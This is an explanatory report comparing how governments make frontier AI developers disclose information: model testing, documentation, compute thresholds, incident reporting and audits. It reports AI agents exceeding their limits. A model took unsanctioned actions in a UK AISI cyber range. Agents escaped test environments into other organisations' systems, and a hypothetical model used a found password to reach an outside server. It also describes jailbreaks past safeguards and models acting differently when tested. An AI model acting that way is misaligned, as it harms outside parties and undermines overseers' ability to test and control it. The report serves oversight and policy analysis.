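# Disclosure regimes for frontier AI models: model submission, documentation, incident reporting and audit access compared

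## What is a disclosure regime for frontier AI, and which instruments does it use?

A disclosure regime for frontier AI is a set of rules on what the developer of a highly capable AI model must reveal, to whom and when, and on who checks it. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, and only a handful of companies train them. Most of the rules date from 2023 or later. They differ considerably but draw on the same four instruments: giving a government body the model to test (model submission), describing the model in writing (documentation), notifying an authority when something goes wrong (incident reporting), and giving independent assessors access to the company (audit access).

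All four instruments address the gap between what developers and outsiders know about a model. Before release, the developer tests the model at length, often in versions without the safeguards built into the public one. After release, it holds the records of how people use the model. Outsiders can use the chat product, perhaps a paid programming interface, and read whatever the company chooses to publish. The gap is widest for models that have not been released. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that developers increasingly run highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. They want developers to disclose these models' capabilities, how staff use them, the safety measures around them and who governs their use.

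*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, warned that regulators who lack such information may aim at the wrong targets or write rules that backfire. It also pointed out that developers don't fully know what their own models can do. Some capabilities appear abruptly as models grow, and users keep finding new ones after release. People discovered that asking a model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems, and years after the launch of OpenAI's GPT-3, one user found a string of characters that made it malfunction. A regime that only passes on what the developer knows will therefore miss capabilities and flaws the developer hasn't found.

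### Accountability

Disclosure is meant both to inform outsiders and to make developers accountable. Bovens's 2007 paper on the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, gave this loosely used term a narrow sense: a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* splits the relationship into the same steps and calls the first one answerability.

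For an AI developer, this means giving an account of its conduct, having somebody check that account, and facing consequences if the account is false or the conduct is bad. A law can easily require only the first step. If a company must publish a safety report but nobody has the authority or expertise to question it, the public gains some information but very little accountability.

### The four instruments

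The instruments differ in what they let outsiders examine. Model submission gives them access to the model itself, documentation to the developer's account of it, incident reporting to information about an event, and audit access to the organisation. Suppose, for example, that a fictional company called Tarn has trained a model called Larch.

Model submission means giving a government body access to the model so that it can run its own tests. Government testers might find, for example, that Larch with its safeguards off wrote working attacks for 14 of the 40 software flaws they gave it.

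Documentation is the developer's written account of a model and how the developer manages its risks. Tarn's report on Larch would give the scores from Tarn's tests, Tarn's judgement that the risk of cyberattacks is below its own limit, and a description of the safeguards.

Incident reporting means notifying an authority of a defined harmful or dangerous event within a set time. For example, Tarn would report that on 3 March a copy of Larch working on the company's own software used a password it had found to reach a server outside its test environment, and that staff shut the copy down five hours later.

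Audit access lets independent assessors examine a developer's models, records and systems and talk to its staff to check its claims. After some weeks with Tarn's files, an auditor might find that Tarn had run its cyber tests on an earlier, weaker version of Larch, and that a manager had refused a request to repeat them.

The government's testers would not be able to see the event of 3 March. Every sentence in Tarn's report could be accurate even if the tests behind it were run on the wrong version. Documentation and incident reports contain what the developer already knows and is willing to write down, whereas testers and auditors can also find things the developer missed.

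These instruments overlap in practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines such auditing as rigorous third-party evaluation of a developer's systems and practices, and verification of its safety and security claims, both based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An auditor may well test the model, as a government body would. The vocabulary is also unsettled. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 measures from 13 frameworks and sorted them into 23 subcategories. It places documentation, incident reporting and outside access to systems under transparency, but audits under operations, and has no separate entry for giving a model to a government. It also found that frameworks differ on what "red teaming", roughly the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, involves and who does it. Because the terms vary so much, it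 is safer to compare the instruments by what they let an outsider see.

Anderljung and colleagues also list employees who report safety problems under legal protection as a source of information for regulators. Because this information comes from individual employees rather than the company, whistleblower protection is better understood as a support for the four instruments than as a fifth instrument.

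### From model cards to a reporting duty, and back

Documentation came first, and it was voluntary. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model and states its intended uses, its performance for different groups of people, and its limits. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House that carried no penalty of their own. They promised to have both staff and outsiders test new models before release, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to publish reports on what their models could and could not do.

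A legal duty followed within months, through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning broad, very large models that could pose a serious risk to security. Companies had to report their training activities, who held the model's weights (the numbers learned in training, with which anyone can run the model), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests. Until the government issued guidance on testing, those results had to cover help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility of a model copying itself. The order relied on the Defense Production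 Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

The department sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. Three days later, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the companies had committed to a set of categories for the tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard. That must have limited what officials could learn, since two companies might report on the same danger using tests that weren't comparable.

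President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the duty less than a year after the survey went out (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). Binding duties now come from elsewhere, including the documentation rules of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. A later federal order, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for voluntary early access to models for up to 30 days. Its Federal Register text authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing".

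### Five choices that every regime makes

Any disclosure regime has to settle five things: what the developer reveals, who receives it, when, what triggers the duty to disclose, and who checks the result. Four months before the revocation, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed turning its one-off survey into regular reporting. The short proposal, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), makes all five choices explicitly.

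| Choice | Question | The Commerce proposal of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | What must the developer reveal? | Current and planned training; who holds the weights and how they protect them; red-team results; other safety and security matters |
| Recipient | Who sees it? | The Bureau, in confidence |
| Timing | When? | Every quarter, with plans for the next six months |
| Trigger | What sets off the duty? | A training run of more than 10^26 operations, or possession of a computing cluster above a set capacity |
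| Checking | Who tests the account? | The Bureau, through follow-up questions |

The choices constrain each other. Because the Bureau would keep the answers confidential, it could ask how a company guards its weights, which would help thieves if made public. The schedule also meant officials could hear of a training run before it began, because a notice due on 15 April had to cover everything planned until 15 October. Under a regime whose deadlines run from public release, officials learn of a model much later, and may never learn of one that the company keeps for its own use.

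Verification was the least developed part of the proposal. After a notification, the Bureau would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. The proposed section did not provide for the government to test the model or visit the company, although the statute, as quoted in the notice, allows the government to inspect records and premises and to take sworn testimony. In Bovens's terms, the Bureau would have been a forum that could ask questions, but it would have had little besides the company's own answers on which to base a judgement.

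None of this would have taken much work. The Bureau estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all respondents together and put the number of companies above the thresholds at between zero and 15. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each. The estimate is the agency's own, but it would have to be far too low for the work to trouble companies of that size.

### Compute thresholds

The proposal's trigger of 10^26 operations is a compute threshold, which is based on the total number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, above which the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and adds further duties. In the US, Executive Order 14110 and later SB 53 set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

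By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. The Commerce proposal specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, since a company that counted it as one could halve its total.

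Lawmakers like to use training compute as a measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet know what the model will be able to do. Anderljung and colleagues made this argument in 2023. They wanted rules for models that *could* have dangerous capabilities and suggested a very large amount of computation as a first filter. They mentioned 10^26 operations as a level that perhaps no model had yet reached, but conceded that their definition was not precise enough for regulation. Executive Order 14110 used the same number that year, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold implies that the danger depends on what a model learns as well as on how much computation its training takes.

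The main weakness is that the thresholds count only the computation used in training. A finished model can do better if it spends more computation on each question, by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's threshold, the revoked US one and the UK's emerging code of practice, and finds that none of them attaches any duty to this later use. In its example, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more computation when answering. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but if they are even roughly right, a developer could sell something as capable as a frontier model while staying under both thresholds and owing no disclosure.

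Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists other ways to stay under a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model (training it further on new material), reusing components of other models, and expanding an existing model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The same paper quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker also co-wrote the 2023 white paper that suggested the 10^26 threshold, although its 24 authors did not all endorse every claim in it.

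Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. A capability that requires 10^26 operations today would require fewer than 10^25 in a little over two years at the slowest rate, or in under seven months at the fastest.

Regulators can revise the training computation threshold, and Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to do so regularly. *The Closing Window* argues for lowering it as training becomes more efficient, so that it keeps catching models with the same dangerous abilities. The Bureau expected that its updates might limit how many more companies came under the duty, which points to a higher threshold. Either change is reasonable, depending on whether the regime is meant to cover a given danger or only the few companies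 at the frontier. Ansari holds that training computation remains useful as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look, but that it cannot govern what happens after training.

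## What does a government learn when it is given a model to test?

Model submission lets a government find out for itself what a model can do, whereas a compute threshold lets a developer work out that it owes a report before anyone knows this. Testers can learn from a single successful run that a model is able to do something dangerous, and from a few weeks of attacks on its safeguards how hard they are to get around. Showing that a model will not do something is much harder. The testers' findings also apply only to the version they tested, with the tools it had at the time.

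Developers in the US and the UK submit models voluntarily. In China, a developer must complete a filing procedure that includes tests before offering a chatbot to the public. The European Commission can demand access to a model when it has grounds to.

### Which models qualify

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, selects models by what they can do. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The same agencies set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached that score, after consulting other officials.

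A developer can estimate its own training computation, but it can't run a secret test on its own model. It has to request the test, which the order allows while the model is still in development. The advantage of this trigger is that it depends directly on dangerous capability, so a small, efficient model that writes excellent attack code can qualify and an enormous one that doesn't can be excluded.

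The drawback is that outsiders can't tell which models are covered or when that changes. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, warned clients that the government could widen or narrow its reviews without public notice or consultation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody with the relevant expertise is in a position to catch its mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. This would take extra time and money, but the centres already have the secure buildings and the staff, and they don't depend on developers for funding.

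The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but wrote mediocre attack code would not be a covered model. Officials who wanted to test it would need another arrangement with the developer.

Once a model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These partners get the model early, for instance to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait considerably longer, so it is a little misleading to describe the period as 30 days before release, as press accounts often do. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave access for three days would still be taking part.

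An earlier draft of the order reportedly set a 90-day window. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but pulled out over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signed order shortens the window and says it does not create any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for new models. Some lawmakers have since proposed making submission compulsory.

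### What the testers get

The order provides for "access" but does not specify its form. More is known about the older agreements between developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. OpenAI and Anthropic have had such agreements since 2024. When CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, it said it had done more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other parts of government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

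Testers want the safeguards off because the public version of a model may refuse to write an attack. A refusal is useful to know about, but it doesn't show whether the model could have written the attack. That capability matters if somebody steals the weights or finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Testers can learn how much of the model's safety depends on the safeguards by running the same tasks with them on and then off.

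Testers can run this kind of test through an interface if the developer switches off the safeguards. With the weights, they could also train the model on additional material to see what abilities emerge, or study its internal computations, but they would then have to protect a file that many people would like to steal. CAISI's announcement does not mention weights.

All of this depends on developers' consent. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, in Tom's Hardware, pointed out that CAISI still had no permanent legal standing when it announced the new agreements. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests by agreement and can lose access if a developer changes its mind.

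### What the tests show

UK AISI publishes more about its testing than its American counterpart does. To test models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, it uses ranges, which are computer networks built to resemble real ones. The testers set a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and leave an AI agent (a model that can use software tools and work through many steps by itself) to find a way in.

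In May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos reportedly completed "The Last Ones", a simulated takeover of a corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also reportedly the first frontier model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in about 3 of 10 attempts. These figures come from Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, which says they have not yet been confirmed against UK AISI's own publication.

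If the figures are right, the model can carry out such an attack in simulation, since one success is enough to show that. How often it would succeed is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 26% to 88% for the network where it succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, and about 7% to 65% for the one where it succeeded in 3 of 10. These intervals overlap so much that the testers couldn't be sure which network was harder for the model. Real networks may be harder than both, because they have staff who notice intruders.

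Tests can also reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for. In another exercise, UK AISI compared an existing range with a new one by testing seven models on them, with 122 runs in total. It gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the classifiers, which are separate systems that detect and block dangerous requests. The instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems that were out of bounds. OpenAI later described how its model GPT-5.6 Sol nevertheless took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the range. UK AISI thinks its instructions may have contributed, because they didn't specify how the agents were allowed to use the open internet.

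The exercise compared test networks, and the unsanctioned actions were an accidental finding, though arguably a more interesting one than another success rate. A developer's report could easily omit such behaviour, because the developer may never have set up the conditions in which it appears. The incident also shows that a government that tests powerful agents takes on some of the risk itself, particularly when it connects them to the internet.

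### How much a clean result proves

If testers run a model 30 times on a task and it never does the dangerous thing, the danger may still not be negligible. A model with a 10% chance of doing it on each run would get through all 30 runs without doing it about 4% of the time, since 0.9^30 ≈ 0.04.

The usual way to interpret a clean result is to ask how high the true failure rate *p* could be before that result became implausible. If the runs are independent, the probability of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper limit at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/*n*, an approximation known as the rule of three.

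| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A popular model handles millions of requests, so it could still fail many times in use even after 1,000 test runs without a failure. If UK AISI divided its 122 runs evenly, it did fewer than nine for each pairing of model and range. Nine runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of 28%.

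The right-hand column holds only if real use resembles the test. The failure rate in ordinary use may be far lower, because testers choose tasks on which a model might fail, while most users ask for help with emails and homework. But attackers can keep trying, and someone with a 3% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

Testers do better to hunt for failures than to repeat the same task. An expert who adapts each prompt to the last response will find weaknesses that thousands of identical runs would miss. But this method doesn't produce a failure rate. If the expert finds nothing, the government has learnt only that they didn't break the model in the time available. That can be good evidence, but its strength depends heavily on how skilled the expert was and how long they had.

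### What followed the American reviews of 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own teams had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

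Three days after the launch, the government used its export control powers to ban access by foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationalities immediately, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government's letter gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the ban to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past the safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration.

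The public doesn't know whether the government's testers missed this technique or saw it and thought it minor. Either way, weeks of official testing didn't settle whether the model was safe to release, and a report from another company outweighed that testing within days. Part of the trouble was that officials and developers had no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored very low on added ability, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right.

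Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, whose account is the only public source for the result, CAISI's researchers found both "extraordinarily strong". The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

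CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is awkward given that the order disclaims licensing, but there is strictly no contradiction, since the ban rested on export law and not on the order. Still, a developer deciding whether to take part in a voluntary review will notice that the same government can withdraw its product overnight. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

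On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limiting access to a small group of vetted partners. *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*, in The Straits Times, reported that the company had presented its plans and the model's capabilities to officials beforehand. The announcement came without any official findings about the model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Calls Government AI Vetting 'Voluntary' Then Says It Shouldn't Exist* (2026) cites an internal memo, first reported by The Information, in which chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. About 20 partners would have access at the start. OpenAI said publicly that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from the developers and cyber defenders who need them.

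The agencies were still designing the framework for voluntary reviews during these events, which may explain some of the improvisation. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it did not release the document, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

GPT-6 Astra, a later case, is the first model that OpenAI has classed as having a critical level of cyber capability. Altman confirmed to Axios that the administration had reviewed it before release, and he called the process productive, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. The public knows little else about the review. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results, or even disclose that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The officials who tested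 Astra may well have learnt a great deal, but outsiders can't tell whether the review changed the model or its release.

### Where submission is compulsory

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this covers most general chatbots. The provider applies through the regulator's provincial office and submits its assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also gives officials access to the model so that they can ask it their own questions.

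TC260-003, a technical document that a national standards committee issued in February 2024, sets the pass marks. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, which range from subversion of state power to discrimination and breaches of commercial secrecy. It draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs two other banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of a sample of at least 300. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those tested. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced TC260-003 in November 2025 and kept the same general approach.

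The samples are large enough to give a fairly precise estimate. If 90% of 1,000 answers are acceptable, the true rate for that bank of questions is within about two percentage points of 90%. But a 90% pass mark also lets through a model that gives 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. That failure rate may be tolerable for rude or politically awkward replies, but it would be absurd for instructions on making a nerve agent. The questions mostly concern what a chatbot may say, so a regulator learns whether the model follows the content rules but very little about whether it could break into a corporate network.

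The provider's model also has to avoid refusing too much, a sensible requirement that Western testing could borrow. A developer can make almost any model look safe by having it refuse everything, and Fable 5's users complained about this kind of overcaution. With a limit on refusals, the provider has to show that the model can tell the questions it should refuse from those it should answer.

The European Union gives its regulator the right to test models without requiring developers to submit every one. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the documents it has requested are not enough. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the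 evaluation and can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce it, and can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. These powers date from August 2026. On paper they are much stronger than CAISI's, but Article 92 doesn't set up routine testing before release. The AI Office needs a reason to evaluate a model. That reason will usually come from documents or an incident, and by then the model may already have millions of users.

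### What a test before release can miss

Thirty days is a short time to examine a frontier model. The Telegraph India's *Sol searching* reported that OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours for automated attacks on GPT-5.6's safeguards. Fitting that into 30 days would take nearly 1,000 GPUs running continuously. Government testers can't match this, but they don't have to repeat the developer's work. They can concentrate on areas where they know more than the developer, such as weapons, where they have classified knowledge. Anthropic has promised computing power and technical staff for official testing, which would help but would make the testers more dependent on the company whose model they are judging.

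A model also changes after the test. Developers retrain it, adjust its safeguards and connect it to new tools, and users combine it with software that the testers never had. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it acknowledged that benchmark results can't account for every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. Governments can test a model again after release. CAISI's agreements cover such assessments, and it examined Fable 5's replacement safeguards within weeks. But repeating the work for every minor update would be impractical, so someone has to decide which changes require a new test, and in a voluntary scheme that will often be the developer.

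Models may also behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested, which weakens any conclusion from good behaviour in particular.

The most awkward gap is internal deployment. The American window comes before a release to partners, and China's filing rules don't apply to a model that the public can't use. A company could therefore run a model on its own research and software for months before any official saw it. Some risks, such as an agent escaping its test environment, don't depend on a release. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute, OpenAI isolated Astra more strictly, monitored everything it did and imposed a restricted period before staff could use it as a coding agent. However, OpenAI set these rules itself and checked its own compliance.

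Governments can test models earlier. CAISI has already evaluated unreleased models, and the June order lets developers submit a model that is still under development. A firm deadline would have to run from the start of internal use, and officials would need to know that the model existed, which they could learn only from the developer or someone who works there.

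## What does written documentation show, and how far can it be trusted?

Documents cover matters that no test can reveal, such as where the training data came from, why the developer thought a release was safe enough, and what it plans to build next. But the developer writes them, and nobody outside the company can check most of what they contain.

### The European documents

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU to produce three documents. Regulators get technical documentation, which describes the model's design, training and testing, and the computation and energy used. Downstream providers, the companies that build products on the model, get information on what it can do and where it fails. The public gets a summary of the content used to train it. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence has to publish only the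 public summary, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Those that don't sign must show compliance by other means and report their measures to the AI Office, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff published by the evaluation group METR, notes that Meta has not signed and that companies outside the Code may face more requests for information.

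The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) combines the technical documentation and the information for downstream companies in a single Model Documentation Form. Crosses beside each item mark who may see it. For example, the AI Office can learn the number of parameters to two significant figures, while national authorities and downstream companies get only a range, such as 500 billion to 1 trillion. A description of the training process goes to regulators but not to downstream companies, and hardware requirements go only to downstream companies.

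The Form recommends short answers, with 20 words on the model's architecture, 400 on how the company trained it and 200 on why the company made its main design choices. This level of detail helps a company that wants to build a product on the model, but it wouldn't help a regulator much in deciding whether the model was dangerous.

Downstream companies receive their part of the Form without asking, and can normally expect answers to further questions within 14 days. The AI Office must request information, stating its legal basis and purpose, and may ask only for items it strictly needs. The developer must update the Form when the facts change and keep old versions for 10 years after the model goes on the market, so that officials can later see what the developer claimed at a given time.

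In July 2025, the AI Office issued a template for the public summary of training data. Developers use it to list the kinds of data they used and the main sources, including the top 10% of scraped domain names by amount of content. A large newspaper can probably find its domain on the list, but can't tell which articles the developer took. A developer that continues training the model on new data has to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

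Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), the developer of a model with systemic risk must also write a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out in general terms how it assesses risks and which ones it will accept. The developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far, which gives officials some advance warning. At least once a year, it must review whether it has kept to the Framework and record any instances where it hasn't.

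The Safety and Security Model Report applies the Framework to a particular model. Among other things, it must contain:

- a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- all test results that matter for understanding the risks, with an account of how the developer ran and scored the tests
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test
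- how the developer has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models
- plans for developing the model further over the next six months

The samples let officials see what a score is based on, although five isn't many. If a tenth of the attempts in a test had the same fault, such as a software crash, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five samples showed it (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). With 50 samples, the chance drops to about 0.5%. The AI Office can ask for more, and it probably should for any test on which the developer's case depends. But more samples wouldn't expose the mistake made by Tarn, the fictional company that tested an outdated version of its model, because the outputs may not show which version produced them.

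The developer sends the Model Report to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market, redacting only what national security law requires. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, provided the developer immediately submits an interim version with a justification for the delay. People could therefore be using a model for three weeks before officials see the test results. The developer publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, which leaves it a good deal of discretion.

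### The Commission's first requests

Developers have had to provide these documents since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. It used its new powers that same month, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The AI Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor joined its informal talks on compliance.

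A public summary is the easiest of these documents to police, since anyone can see whether it exists. A year after the duty began, more than 30 companies had failed to publish one, which is not encouraging. Some of them may not have been late, though, because the Act gives companies until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the EU market before August 2025.

The legal force of the requests is in some doubt. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and calls them legally binding. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". A company has no duty to answer a simple request about an AI system. For general-purpose models, though, Article 101 of the Act allows fines for ignoring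 a request or answering it falsely, so a developer would be unwise to treat a reply as optional because of the title.

On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems during the summer. Both companies had filed incident reports, but Virkkunen said that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learnt of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Uuk (2026) adds in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments, and about reports that newer models are technically harder to monitor.

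OpenAI and Anthropic replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both, possibly delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

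The Commission is building secure test environments so that it can examine the most advanced models itself and not always depend on written documentation, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German site Heise. Uuk summarises an open letter that urges EU leaders to move faster on this. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results.

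### California's documents

SB 53 came into force in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 operations. It adds duties for "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish on its website a frontier AI framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, involves third parties, protects its model weights and governs itself. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. As Kodama and Chen stress, the framework is binding, and a company that breaks its own published rules can face a fine. The threat of a fine gives the document some force, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

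The transparency report accompanies a new or substantially modified model. Under Section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code, every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The section sets no minimum level of detail.

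Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, a large developer sends the California Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. On that wording, a company that carried out few assessments would have little to summarise, although its framework must describe how it manages these risks.

| Document | Main contents | Recipient | Update rule |
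|---|---|---|---|
| **EU: technical documentation** | Design, training, testing, computation and energy | AI Office and national authorities, on request | When relevant facts change |
| **EU: downstream information** | Abilities, limits, uses and technical requirements | Companies building on the model | When relevant facts change |
| **EU: training-data summary** | Types and main sources of data | Public | Every six months if training continues on new data, or sooner |
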